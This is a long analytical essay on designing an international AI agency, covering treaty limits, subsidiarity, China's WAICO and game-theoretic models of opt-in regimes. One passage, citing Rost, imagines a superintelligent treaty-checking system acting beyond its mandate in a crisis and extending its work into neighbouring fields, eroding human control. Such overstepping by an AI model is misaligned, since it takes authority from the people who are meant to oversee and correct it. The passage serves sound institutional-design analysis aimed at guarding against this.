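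Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body needed consensus, so one country could block them. The Obama administration blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked all new appointments. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a new appeal.

This stopped the Appellate Body from expanding its powers, but it also let a losing government block a ruling by filing an appeal that no judges were left to hear. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same in 2023 after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs. The EU, China, Japan and several dozen other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, so appeals can still be resolved between countries that join the arrangement.

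Withholding money is even less precise. In the early 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN's force in the Congo, which they considered improperly authorised. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were legitimate UN expenses, but both countries still refused to pay. The General Assembly then held almost an entire session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether countries so far behind on their dues had lost the right to vote.

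The recent funding shortage is larger and has less to do with any particular excess. The United States, which is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, paid nothing towards it in 2025. That October, UN officials said they would have to withdraw about a quarter of the peacekeepers in nine missions. In December, the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before. These cuts have reduced what the UN can do on the ground, but they do little to address fears of a world legislature. They hardly affect the Security Council's ability to make general rules, because passing a resolution costs almost nothing.

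Some powers are never used. Article 43 of the UN Charter commits members to make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements. Military representatives of the five permanent members began planning these forces in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted the five to contribute equally in every category, while the United States wanted each to supply what it could best provide. The representatives had given up by 1948, and no country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. If the plan had worked, the UN would have come much closer to having its own force, which is part of point 6 of the seven-point test.

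The Security Council borrows peacekeepers from national governments or authorises willing countries to fight, as it did over Kuwait in 1990. This leaves governments in control of their armies, but it can delay deployment. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council approved a force of 5,500, but governments took nearly six months to provide the troops, and by then the genocide was over.

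In each of these cases, governments limited an organisation's power by stopping it from doing part of its job. Bowen, Broz and Schneider reach a related conclusion from a model of trade policy, in which international organisations can never make governments take full account of the harm they cause abroad if sovereignty has priority. That loss may be tolerable for a trade court, but an AI agency that lost its inspectors during a dispute over its powers might miss the training run it was set up to detect.

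Large countries can also use these methods much more easily. Only a major contributor can leave an organisation seriously short of money by withholding funds, and a small country that blocked every appointment would come under heavy pressure to stop. Smaller members would have to rely mainly on protections in the treaty.

### Drafting devices and how they have performed

Of the possible limits on mandate growth, a closed list of powers has the best statistical support. Lenz and colleagues compared regional organisations whose founding treaties set a specific goal, such as free trade, with those that had an open-ended one, such as an "ever closer union". Organisations with a specific goal gained an average of 3.1 of 25 possible policy areas over their lifetimes, while those with an open-ended goal gained 8.1. After adjustment for other differences, the open-ended organisations gained about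 0.14 more policy areas a year, or one extra every seven years. *Institutional pioneers in world politics* finds that increases in the EU's delegated authority were followed by increases in other organisations only when those organisations had open-ended goals.

Governments that wanted an organisation to grow may have chosen vague treaty language for that reason, so the wording may not explain all of the growth. Lenz and colleagues tried to account for this by using the members' shared history, such as a common colonial past, to predict which type of treaty they would sign, and the link between vague wording and growth held. However, a closed goal is different from a closed list of powers, and their sample contained no global bodies.

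The court cases suggest that the list should say what the agency may not do, and should leave out any final clause like the WHO's, which could be read as letting an agency do whatever its objective requires. In the 1996 opinion, the judges quoted an older ruling that an international commission may use its assigned functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricts them. An AI treaty could state that the agency may inspect large data centres but may not read private messages or license ordinary software. Such a prohibition is much weaker if nobody outside the organisation can enforce it. The WTO's rules also contained an explicit restriction, and the argument over whether its judges had respected it helped to bring down the Appellate Body.

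Expiry dates have usually been a weak limit on mandates. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired on 23 July 2002, after its 50-year term. By then the Community shared its institutions with a much larger organisation, which took over its remaining tasks and assets. Only four of the 218 organisations that had ended by 2015 did so because their treaties expired. The Security Council set up a committee under resolution 1540 for two years and has kept renewing it.

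An expiry date has more effect when a single opponent can block renewal. In February 1999, shortly after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed an extension of the UN force on Macedonia's borders. The force had to stop work just before war in neighbouring Kosovo drove hundreds of thousands of refugees into Macedonia. For an AI agency, it would probably be safer to set expiry dates for particular emergency powers than for the whole treaty, and to require a large majority for renewal without giving anyone a veto.

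Separate ratification of new powers has protected consent better, as the IAEA's Additional Protocol and the EU's main treaties show. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court applied a similar idea to the Lisbon Treaty, which lets EU leaders move some subjects from unanimous to majority voting without a new treaty. The court insisted that the German parliament should have the final say on such a change (FEPS's *Ruling of the German Constitutional Court on the Lisbon Reform Treaty*, 2009).

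Requiring members to ratify changes causes delay, which can lead governments to abandon the requirement. As the International Maritime Organization's membership grew, it became harder to get two-thirds of members to ratify changes. Since 1972 it has used a procedure that presumes a state has agreed unless it objects in time. An AI treaty could use this faster procedure to adjust a computing limit but still require full ratification before its agency could inspect a new kind of site. Without the faster procedure, members might loosen the ratification rule for all changes once it became inconvenient.

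Outside review is the only one of these devices that can stop a particular act without disrupting the rest of the agency's work, but it is slow. The WHO waited almost three years for its answer, and the German ruling on bond purchases came more than five years after the purchases began. An AI treaty could let any member refer a new measure to an independent court, which would have to give a binding answer within a few months. The treaty would also need to keep the court from running out of judges, as the Appellate Body did, for instance by having judges elected by majority and keeping them in office until their successors arrive. Both rules already apply at the International Court of Justice.

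A court like that would make the final decision on what powers the agency has, which comes close to point 3 of the test. Its judges might interpret the treaty as broadly as the European court interpreted the EU's treaties. Members could still overrule the court by amending the treaty, provided that amendments did not need unanimity.

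## Whether subsidiarity can restrain a higher authority

A treaty can list an agency's powers without settling when the agency should use them. An AI agency with the power to set testing standards might set them for hospital software in every country, even where national health regulators could do the job well. Subsidiarity is supposed to prevent this by requiring anyone who wants to move a task to a higher authority to show first that lower levels cannot do it well enough.

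Thiel doesn't expect subsidiarity to help much, and the history of the idea partly supports him. Several popes have used it to defend local communities, and at least one of them argued for a world political authority in the same document.

### An old idea with two sides

In 1571 a synod of Calvinist churches met at Emden, in north-west Germany, and agreed that no church should rule over another. The synod would deal only with problems that congregations and their regional assemblies could not solve, according to Political Theology Network's *Subsidiarity from Below*. Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist political thinker who became Emden's chief legal officer in 1604, had a similar view of the state. In his theory, communities give individuals the supports (*subsidia*) they need. The communities then form a state by covenant, and the state coordinates them by agreement.

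The classic statement came much later, from Pius XI (1931), in *Quadragesimo Anno*, an encyclical (papal letter) on the economy. He thought the collapse of guilds and similar associations had left only individuals and an overburdened state. He called it an injustice and "a grave evil" to give a higher association work that lower ones can do. The noun "subsidiarity" is not in his text. According to Philosophy Now, it first appeared in a German translation that year and reached English in 1936.

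The same passage also justifies moving tasks upwards. Pius XI accepted that only large associations could now do many things that small ones had once done. He expected a state freed from minor business to be stronger at the work only it could do, and he wanted countries to cooperate economically through "wisely conceived pacts and institutions". E-International Relations calls the two sides negative subsidiarity, which forbids unnecessary action by the higher level, and positive subsidiarity, which requires the higher level to act when lower ones cannot achieve an aim alone.

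The positive side of subsidiarity is old, and it appears outside Europe too. In *Subsidiarity* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Follesdal writes that the Confucian thinker Mencius gave families the first responsibility for people in need, then the local community, and finally the ruler. China's Song and Ming dynasties kept public granaries as a last resort and punished officials who neglected them.

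Subsidiarity favors keeping tasks at lower levels, but most definitions protect a lower unit only if it can deal with the problem, as Da Silva and Weinstock note in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*. The principle is therefore not a dependable barrier to world government. How much it restrains a higher authority depends on how easily someone can show that the lower levels have failed, and on who has to be convinced.

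### The same principle with and without a veto

People who agree on subsidiarity can still disagree widely about what it means for a government facing an international rule. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) compares five theories of subsidiarity, roughly in order of how much authority they leave to the member units. The first four have very different implications if most countries want to limit large AI training runs and one refuses.

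| Theory | What subsidiarity is for | Could the country block the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Althusius | Protecting communities from interference | Yes: common action needs every unit's agreement |
| American confederalists | Preventing central tyranny | Yes, alone or as part of a large enough minority |
| Economic federalism | Supplying public goods efficiently | No: the others may overrule a free-rider |
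| Catholic personalism | Helping each person to develop | No: the centre may act for the common good, and may interpret the principle too |

The fifth theory, liberal contractualism, comes last in their order.

The theories with vetoes restrain a central authority best, but they also protect bad governments. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli criticise Althusius for giving no standard for how a community should treat its own members. Many people long thought that a related Calvinist tradition justified apartheid South Africa's "homelands", although the government forced Black South Africans into these units, which did little to support them. The confederalists have a similar problem. James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution, argued that a majority can oppress a minority more easily in a small community, where fewer rival groups can oppose it.

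Follesdal finds theories that promote the interests of individuals more convincing than those that mainly protect the immunity of states, but accepts that the individual-focused theories give subsidiarity weaker support. This is awkward for anyone who hopes the principle will prevent a world state. Under the theories that most restrain a central authority, a government that used AI to watch its citizens would have a good case for invoking subsidiarity to keep foreign inspectors out.

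### What happened when Europe made it law

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made subsidiarity a general rule of European law. The current version, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, covers subjects on which both the EU and its members can legislate. It allows the EU to act only if members cannot sufficiently achieve the aim at national, regional or local level and the EU can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". A separate proportionality rule limits how far that action may go.

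Since 2009 national parliaments have been able to object before a proposal becomes law. They have eight weeks to send a reasoned objection. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two, so the current 27 members have 54 votes. If objections reach a third of the votes (18), or a quarter (14) for police cooperation and criminal justice, they trigger a "yellow card" and the European Commission must review its proposal. It can then keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons.

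Parliaments reached the threshold three times in the system's first decade. The totals were slightly higher in 2013 and 2016 because the EU then had 28 members.

| Year | Proposal | Objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike in cross-border disputes, known as Monti II | 19 of 54 votes (18 needed) | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European public prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget | 18 of 56 votes (14 needed) | The Commission kept it, and 20 countries set up the office among themselves in 2017 |
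| 2016 | Pay for workers whose employers send them temporarily to another EU country | 22 of 56 votes (19 needed) | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

The Commission withdrew its 2012 proposal after parliaments objected, but it said it did so because governments did not support the proposal, and denied that it had breached subsidiarity. According to legal scholars whom Rost (2026) cites in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, most of the parliaments' objections were about the policy's merits rather than subsidiarity. In 2016, ten of the eleven countries whose parliaments objected were in central and eastern Europe, where many employers benefited from the old pay rules. The yellow card has therefore mostly served to reveal political opposition early, which is useful but much weaker than a veto.

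The EU's Court of Justice has been no stricter. In more than thirty years it seems never to have struck down an EU law for breaching subsidiarity. In 2010 it upheld price caps on mobile roaming, accepting that the EU could reasonably regulate both wholesale and retail charges because they were so closely connected. In 2016 Poland argued that national governments should decide whether to ban menthol cigarettes, because only a few countries had many menthol smokers. The court answered that the EU could pursue its connected aims of better health and common rules for the single market better than its members could. When a higher authority aims to have the same rule everywhere, no country can achieve that aim alone.

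The court has been more willing to strike down laws because the EU lacked the power to make them than because they breached subsidiarity. In 2000 it annulled a directive against almost all tobacco advertising because the EU's single-market powers did not cover such a broad ban. Judges can decide whether a treaty grants a power by reading it, but they would have to predict what 27 governments would do to decide whether those governments could have dealt with a problem well enough. On that question they have mostly deferred to the legislators. An AI agency's members should therefore expect more protection from a closed list of powers than from a general promise to respect subsidiarity.

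### The Catholic argument over AI

Catholic teaching shows most clearly how subsidiarity can support a strong authority. In *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict XVI (2009) wrote that the governance of globalisation needed several levels working together to avoid producing "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature". The same encyclical saw an urgent need for "a true world political authority". Its tasks would include managing the global economy, achieving disarmament, ensuring food security, protecting the environment and regulating migration.

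Benedict shared Thiel's fear of a universal tyranny but drew a different conclusion. He thought that without a higher authority, the balance of power among the strongest nations might determine international law. His proposal for such an authority provoked an outcry, and Williams (2010), in *Global Governance and the Universal Common Good*, attributes some of the resistance to people's experience of the United Nations. Commonweal's *In Defense of Politics* defended Benedict by interpreting subsidiarity as a matter of proper scale, since the state is too big for some functions and too small for others.

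By the seven-point test, the authority Benedict XVI proposed would come much closer to a world government than the IAEA does. It would cover a very wide field and have the power to "ensure compliance with its decisions from all parties". He wanted law and subsidiarity to limit it, but he names no court or other body in the passage to enforce those limits. The European record suggests this omission is serious.

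In the newest encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026, Leo XIV is more cautious about world institutions and much more worried about companies. He asks for more effective international institutions that protect the common good without "compromising the legitimate diversity of peoples and nations" (paragraph 64). Paragraphs 68 to 70 restate the traditional principle of subsidiarity, including the duty of higher institutions to help lower ones. Paragraph 71 takes a new step, saying that in the digital world "the highest level is not the State" but the large technology companies, whose control of access, data and expertise gives them real power over everyday life.

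On this view, subsidiarity restrains companies first. Leo XIV wants independent checks on them, transparency about their algorithms, fair access to data and ways to seek redress. States and transnational institutions should make the rules that give schools, associations and local communities a say (paragraph 72).

Calling a company a "level" stretches the idea, because customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a state. But the term fits fairly well when a school or a small country depends on one of a few AI suppliers and cannot negotiate the terms. The encyclical's argument could also count against a global AI agency. Leo XIV complains about confining communities to oversight after others have set the standards. An agency that wrote every standard itself and left countries to monitor compliance would confine them in the same way.

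*The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy*, from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, replies that subsidiarity counts against international regulation. It argues that the Church has traditionally used the principle to limit the state, and that private arrangements usually fit it better than regulation does. It also denies that AI has monopolies, pointing to newer developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. On this reading of subsidiarity, a global body should not take over if markets under the law, or national rules, can protect the public. The US government's claim that AI governance must be local rests on a similar view.

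ITIF is right that the burden of proof lies with those who want to centralise, but its account of subsidiarity's history is less reliable. It says that *Quadragesimo Anno* broadly praised a system in which firms had "a certain monopoly privilege". But Pius XI was describing official syndicates of workers and employers, and he went on to report fears that the state was "substituting itself for free activity". He also wrote that the "economic dictatorship" that had displaced free competition needed strong restraint, so the tradition included concern about private power from the start.

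Mises Wire's *Magnifica Humanitas, AI, and the State* goes further and concludes that nobody, including legislators, should write the rules for everyone else. That would rule out national laws as well as global ones, and it is hard to reconcile with Pius XI, who gave the state the tasks of "directing, watching, urging, restraining". The article is more convincing when it says that regulators are as fallible as the people they regulate. The Martens Centre's *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Christian-democratic reading, seems closer to the tradition. It treats subsidiarity as a way to keep people involved in decisions, which an overbearing state or a concentrated market can prevent.

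None of these writers can settle the general question of whether AI needs international rules. ITIF asks why national rules would be insufficient, and the answer is very different for school software than for the largest training runs.

### When the higher level is always more capable

Comparing the abilities of each level does not restrain the higher one if it is better at everything. Rost examines an extreme case in which the higher authority is an AI rather than an international agency run by people. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

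Under subsidiarity, a higher authority normally takes on a task only when lower levels cannot do it well enough. If the AI can do almost any task of government better than people can, it meets this condition on one subject after another. Rost describes three ways human authority could then erode and suggests a different defence against each.

- Legislatures see how well the system does its first job and give it others. Every step is lawful, but together the steps leave people with little to decide. A constitution that is hard to change would slow this down.
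- In a crisis the system acts beyond its mandate, and its success makes later approval likely. Governments could agree on emergency rules in advance.
- Complex problems overlap, so the system can always find a reason to extend its work into a neighbouring field. An independent body could rule on the boundaries.

Rost answers the argument from superior performance by appealing to self-determination. A community may reasonably prefer to govern itself even when someone else would do it better, because taking part in its own government has value for it. Better results cannot refute this, because that value does not depend on them. But institutions still have to enforce the community's choice against a system that may be able to get around them. Rost thinks better institutional design might solve the problem of scope, for example through limits that an independent reviewer can enforce. He is less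 hopeful that people could hold such a system to account if they could not follow its reasoning.

An agency of human inspectors would not have this kind of advantage, and national experts could check its work. But all three kinds of erosion have happened under human institutions. EU members transferred powers treaty by treaty, the Security Council began to legislate after the September 11 attacks, and the spillover Haas described closely resembles the third kind. An agency that employed most of the people able to test frontier models could also easily show that national governments could not do the testing.

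Subsidiarity also has a positive side, the duty of higher authorities to help lower ones act for themselves, which suggests that the agency should help countries build their own expertise. This costs more than doing everything centrally, and some governments may never have enough experts. But it would keep comparisons between the agency and national governments from automatically favoring the agency.

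In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) also propose spreading power over AI across several centres. They treat some AI systems as actors alongside people, states and companies, with federal checks and balances among the four. They acknowledge that their design presupposes liberal democracies, which leaves out China.

### Which AI tasks belong at which level

The self-determination argument is strongest when a community bears the consequences of its own choice, and much weaker when the choice endangers people elsewhere, who have an equal claim to govern themselves. Three considerations therefore help decide which level of authority should handle a task: where its effects fall, whether a lower level could manage it with some help, and whether a single refusal would defeat its purpose. They lead to different results for the following five AI tasks.

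| Task | Main level | Reason | What a higher level should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom use | Schools and local education authorities | The effects fall mostly on local pupils, whose languages and needs differ, and a school can reverse a bad choice | National rules on children's data and fair contracts with suppliers |
| Liability for harm | States, or regional bodies such as the EU | Courts need to fit AI claims into their existing law on damages | Agreements to enforce judgments against foreign companies |
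| Incident reporting | National regulators | They can demand records from a company and fine it for silence | A common format, and fast warnings to other countries about serious incidents |
| Evaluation methods | An international network of AI institutes | Results are more useful when countries can compare them | Little compulsion, but money and training for countries that lack experts |
| Frontier training limits | A global body, or at least every state able to host such runs | One country that refuses can expose all the others to the danger | The global body sets and verifies the limit, while states license and punish companies |

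Classroom use of AI is the easiest case for local control. If one city lets pupils write essays with AI and another forbids it, each can learn from the other's results. A global rule would prevent that comparison and gain almost nothing.

Liability is less clear, because a model run by an American company may harm someone in Kenya. But countries differ in how they assess damages and in what a victim has to prove, and a single world law would disrupt areas of law far beyond AI. Even in the EU, the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop a proposed directive on AI liability because it foresaw no agreement.

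Incident reporting and evaluation work best when countries share information and keep their own powers to act on it. A regulator in one country may be the first to learn that a model helps people attack power stations, and other countries need to know within hours. But they don't need a world regulator that receives every report of a faulty chatbot. Evaluators also gain from a common method, as long as each country can add its own tests.

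Frontier training limits are the only one of the five tasks with a strong case for binding global authority. The United States and China are each able to limit training runs on their own territory, but each may be unwilling because the other could then take the lead. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli raise this problem for Canada, where the Supreme Court asks whether provinces are unable to deal with a matter before it allows some kinds of federal law. They ask what the federal government should do about provinces that are able but unwilling.

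Canada's Supreme Court gave a partial answer in 2021, when it upheld a national minimum price on carbon emissions. It reasoned that one province's refusal could undermine the whole effort and harm the others. But provinces could still design their own pricing systems, and the federal one applied only where those fell short. A global limit on AI training could work the same way, with national regulators enforcing a common ceiling. However, no AI agency could overrule the United States the way Canada's federal government can overrule a province.

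This allocation also assumes that very large training runs are dangerous enough to need a limit. Someone who doubts that, as the US government does, would leave all five tasks to states, companies or voluntary networks. That disagreement is about the size of the risk, so subsidiarity cannot settle it.

### Who decides which level should act

Someone has to apply the principle when governments disagree, and every possible judge has a conflict of interest or a weakness. If each state judged for itself, the states that mattered most could declare their own rules sufficient and ignore the agency. If the agency judged, it would be deciding the limits of its own powers, which is point 3 of the test. An independent court would be less partial, but the EU's judges have deferred to the legislature in every subsidiarity case. Germany's constitutional court has kept a right to review EU powers, partly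 because it does not rely on those judges alone.

Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, sees "an essential contradiction" in the principle. Subsidiarity appeals to the ability of local bodies to make their own decisions, yet it also depends on a general account of which level ought to decide. The Catholic Church can manage this contradiction because its members accept a common purpose and a common hierarchy, but states share neither.

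A yellow card for AI would be fairer than leaving the question to the agency, though it would need changes. If a review required a third of the UN's 193 members, or 65 states, the United States and China could not trigger one without many others, and a large group of states with no frontier developers could trigger one easily. Parliaments could not play the same role everywhere, because some, like China's, do not openly oppose their governments. Eight weeks would be reasonable for reviewing a new testing standard but far too long for an emergency order, since a 100-day training run could be more than half finished by then. In an emergency, the agency could issue an order that took effect immediately but lapsed unless members confirmed it within a few days.

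Treaty drafters could also make the judges' job easier by allowing the agency to act only when specific, verifiable conditions are met. A court will struggle to decide whether states "cannot sufficiently achieve" safe AI, but it can decide whether a training run exceeded a stated size, or whether a country has a regulator with the legal power to inspect data centres. With conditions like these in the treaty, states would settle most questions of subsidiarity during the negotiations, when each could still refuse to sign.

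Even then, the negotiators would need to agree on what the agency is for. Follesdal concludes that subsidiarity helps only when the ultimate objectives are already settled, and cannot resolve conflicts between authorities that pursue different ones. A government that mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe and one that mainly wants to win the AI race could both accept subsidiarity in good faith and still disagree about whether national regulation had failed.

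## Whether an opt-in regime can bind the states that matter

A global limit on the largest AI training runs would need the consent of every country able to host one, unless some authority could overrule those that refused. Most proposals rely on opt-in rules, which bind only the states that have expressly accepted them. The governments whose restraint everyone else needs can therefore stay out. A treaty can still influence their decision through its rules of entry and penalties on outsiders.

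### Clubs and open doors

Some international bodies admit only countries that share certain values. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries founded in 2020, ties membership to human rights and democratic values. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention, in its Greek version (*Σύμβαση-πλαίσιο του Συμβουλίου της Ευρώπης σχετικά με την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*), similarly supports extending cooperation to other states with the same values. Such a group can reach beyond its home region. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), 11 states outside the Council helped negotiate the convention, including the United States, Japan and Israel.

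Countries that already trust each other can agree on stricter rules. But if they admit only countries that share their values, they may exclude the country whose AI work worries them most. A body open to every state avoids this problem but usually has to accept weaker rules.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose open membership for its AI governance body. Premier Li Qiang announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, but no country formally said it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among them. Brazil, South Africa and Kenya also signed.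 Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

By November, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify its agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

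Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. The sovereignty row in the table below comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

| Subject | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Field | Civilian AI only: training, matching suppliers with countries that need them, and coordinating rules and technical standards |
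| Sovereignty | Respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and for the purposes of the UN Charter |
| Entry | Open to any state, with the Council of members approving applications but no stated criteria |
| Voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting; two-thirds of all members must attend |
| Funding | Dues based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, income from projects, and gifts from governments, companies or individuals if the Council approves |
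| Exit | Written notice of at least a year |

Members pool more sovereignty under the voting rule than the emphasis on sovereignty might suggest. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes could then carry a decision against the other eight present. With the original 29 members and a quorum of 20, 14 votes would be enough. Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds. He also worries that with only three members, a single vote could decide everything, but that could happen only if one of the two members present abstained.

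An outvoted member currently risks little, because none of WAICO's listed functions lets it inspect a data centre, punish a state or limit what anyone builds. On the seven-point test, WAICO is therefore about as far from a world government as the Universal Postal Union, whose system of dues it borrows. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later issue binding principles without a new treaty, which would make the two-thirds rule matter much more.

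Observers disagree about what WAICO is for. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects it to make China's state-centred approach to AI look normal. In the same collection, Veronika Blablová sees it mainly as a framework for China's existing bilateral work, and thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the country's cheap open models than through official documents. Both could be right, but it is too early to tell because the organisation has hardly begun work. WAICO attracted members quickly while requiring very little of them, and China accepts no limit on its frontier models by joining.

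### A study of fifteen AI instruments

In June, a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI bodies, agreements and laws. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. From public documents, the team recorded how each instrument admits members and scored the breadth of its membership from 0 (a small club) to 1 (open to all). They also gave each instrument up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

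They also scored the emphasis on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an orientation index: (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety). These are seven of the fifteen results.

| Instrument | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
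| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Open | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Open | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combined open membership, no values test and a development-centred agenda. They acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently, and that nobody tested whether a second coder would agree. They also acknowledge that they chose the two main axes in advance, judged WAICO by its stated intentions, and covered only fifteen of the field's more than a hundred institutions. Differences in scoring matter a good deal here because UNESCO's recommendation is only half a point from China's 2023 initiative, and scoring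 one principle one step differently would close that gap.

The July treaty broadly matches the study's three predictions. Of the first 37 members, SESEC counts 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The treaty has no values test. Few of its members also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, though Brazil, Senegal and Serbia do.

However, the two camps are less separate than they appear in the index. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and the Finnish–Norwegian call, and belongs to the network of AI institutes. Most countries can join several bodies because none of them demands much. A body that required real restraint would have more difficulty attracting members, since a country might prefer to leave the restraint to others.

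### Why a holdout can do better than a member

Suppose there are ten equal states. A state that complies with an AI treaty loses 3 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. If one defects while the other nine comply, it gets 9, because it benefits from their restraint without giving up anything itself. Every state has the same incentive to defect, and if they all do, each gets 0.

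Now suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on every outsider, for example by restricting trade. If *m* other states are already in, joining yields (*m* + 1) − 3 and staying out yields *m* − 0.5*m*, so joining is better once *m* is greater than 4.

| Other states already in | Join | Stay out, no penalty | Stay out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
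| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

With the penalty, no state wants to join first, but each wants to join once enough others have. A treaty can remove the need for a first mover by taking effect only after six of the ten states have ratified it. Each of the six would then lose by leaving, and the other four would gain by joining. All ten end up in the treaty, though each keeps its legal right to refuse.

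### Two states that can stay outside

This result depends on the states being equal. Suppose two of the ten lead the world in AI and sell chips or models to the other eight. An ordinary member can now hurt a leader by only 0.1, while the leaders can still hurt each other by 0.5. If all nine other states join, a leader gets 7 by joining but 9 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 7.7 by staying out.

The leaders' restraint would also matter far more than anyone else's. Suppose each leader's restraint is worth 4 to every state but costs that leader 7, because it gives up part of a large industry. An ordinary state's restraint is worth only 0.25 to every state and still costs that state 3. If everyone complies, the benefit to each state is still 10. The table shows what happens if all eight ordinary states have joined.

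| | Leader that complies | Leader that stays out | Each ordinary state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaders comply | 3 | n/a | 7 |
| One leader complies | −1 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Neither leader complies | n/a | 1.2 | −1 |

Each leader does better outside the regime whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 3 they each get when both join to the 1.2 they each get when both stay out. The ten-state problem has become a prisoner's dilemma between two states, and the other eight have little influence on the outcome. A leader loses 3 more by complying than it gains from its own restraint, so a total penalty above 3 would bring it in. The eight ordinary states could reach a total of 4 if each imposed 0.5, as in the equal case, but they depend on the leaders too much to penalize them that heavily.

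Without the leaders, each of the eight ordinary states loses 1 by complying and would be better off with no treaty. But a state that left alone would face penalties from the other seven and end up with −1.75, so none leaves. Penalties can therefore keep states in a treaty that doesn't benefit them. These numbers are invented, and real governments can't calculate their gains so precisely.

### What environmental treaties suggest

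In a 1994 article, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Without penalties, a group of four would hold together among the ten equal states. Each member would get 1, and if one left, the other three would only break even and have no reason to continue. The six outsiders would get 4 each. The ten states together would gain 28, compared with 70 if everyone complied. More generally, Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

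His later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) covers a more hopeful case, in which the outcome depends on the weakest effort. No country was fully safe from smallpox until every country had eliminated it, so a country that let the disease survive at home gained nothing from the others' success. An AI that could escape human control might be similar. If the ten equal states get their benefit of 10 only when all ten comply, a state that defects alone gets 0 instead of 9, so it has no reason to defect.

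Mistrust is then the main difficulty, because a state that complies while another cheats loses 3. A state does better by complying only if each of the other nine is more than about 87% likely to comply (assuming they decide independently), so inspections are very valuable.

Whether powerful states would join an opt-in regime depends heavily on what their governments believe about the technology. A government has little to gain from building superintelligence alone if it expects the technology to endanger everyone, but a great deal to gain if it expects a decisive advantage over its rivals. The US administration's doubts about existential risk may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than its dislike of international bodies.

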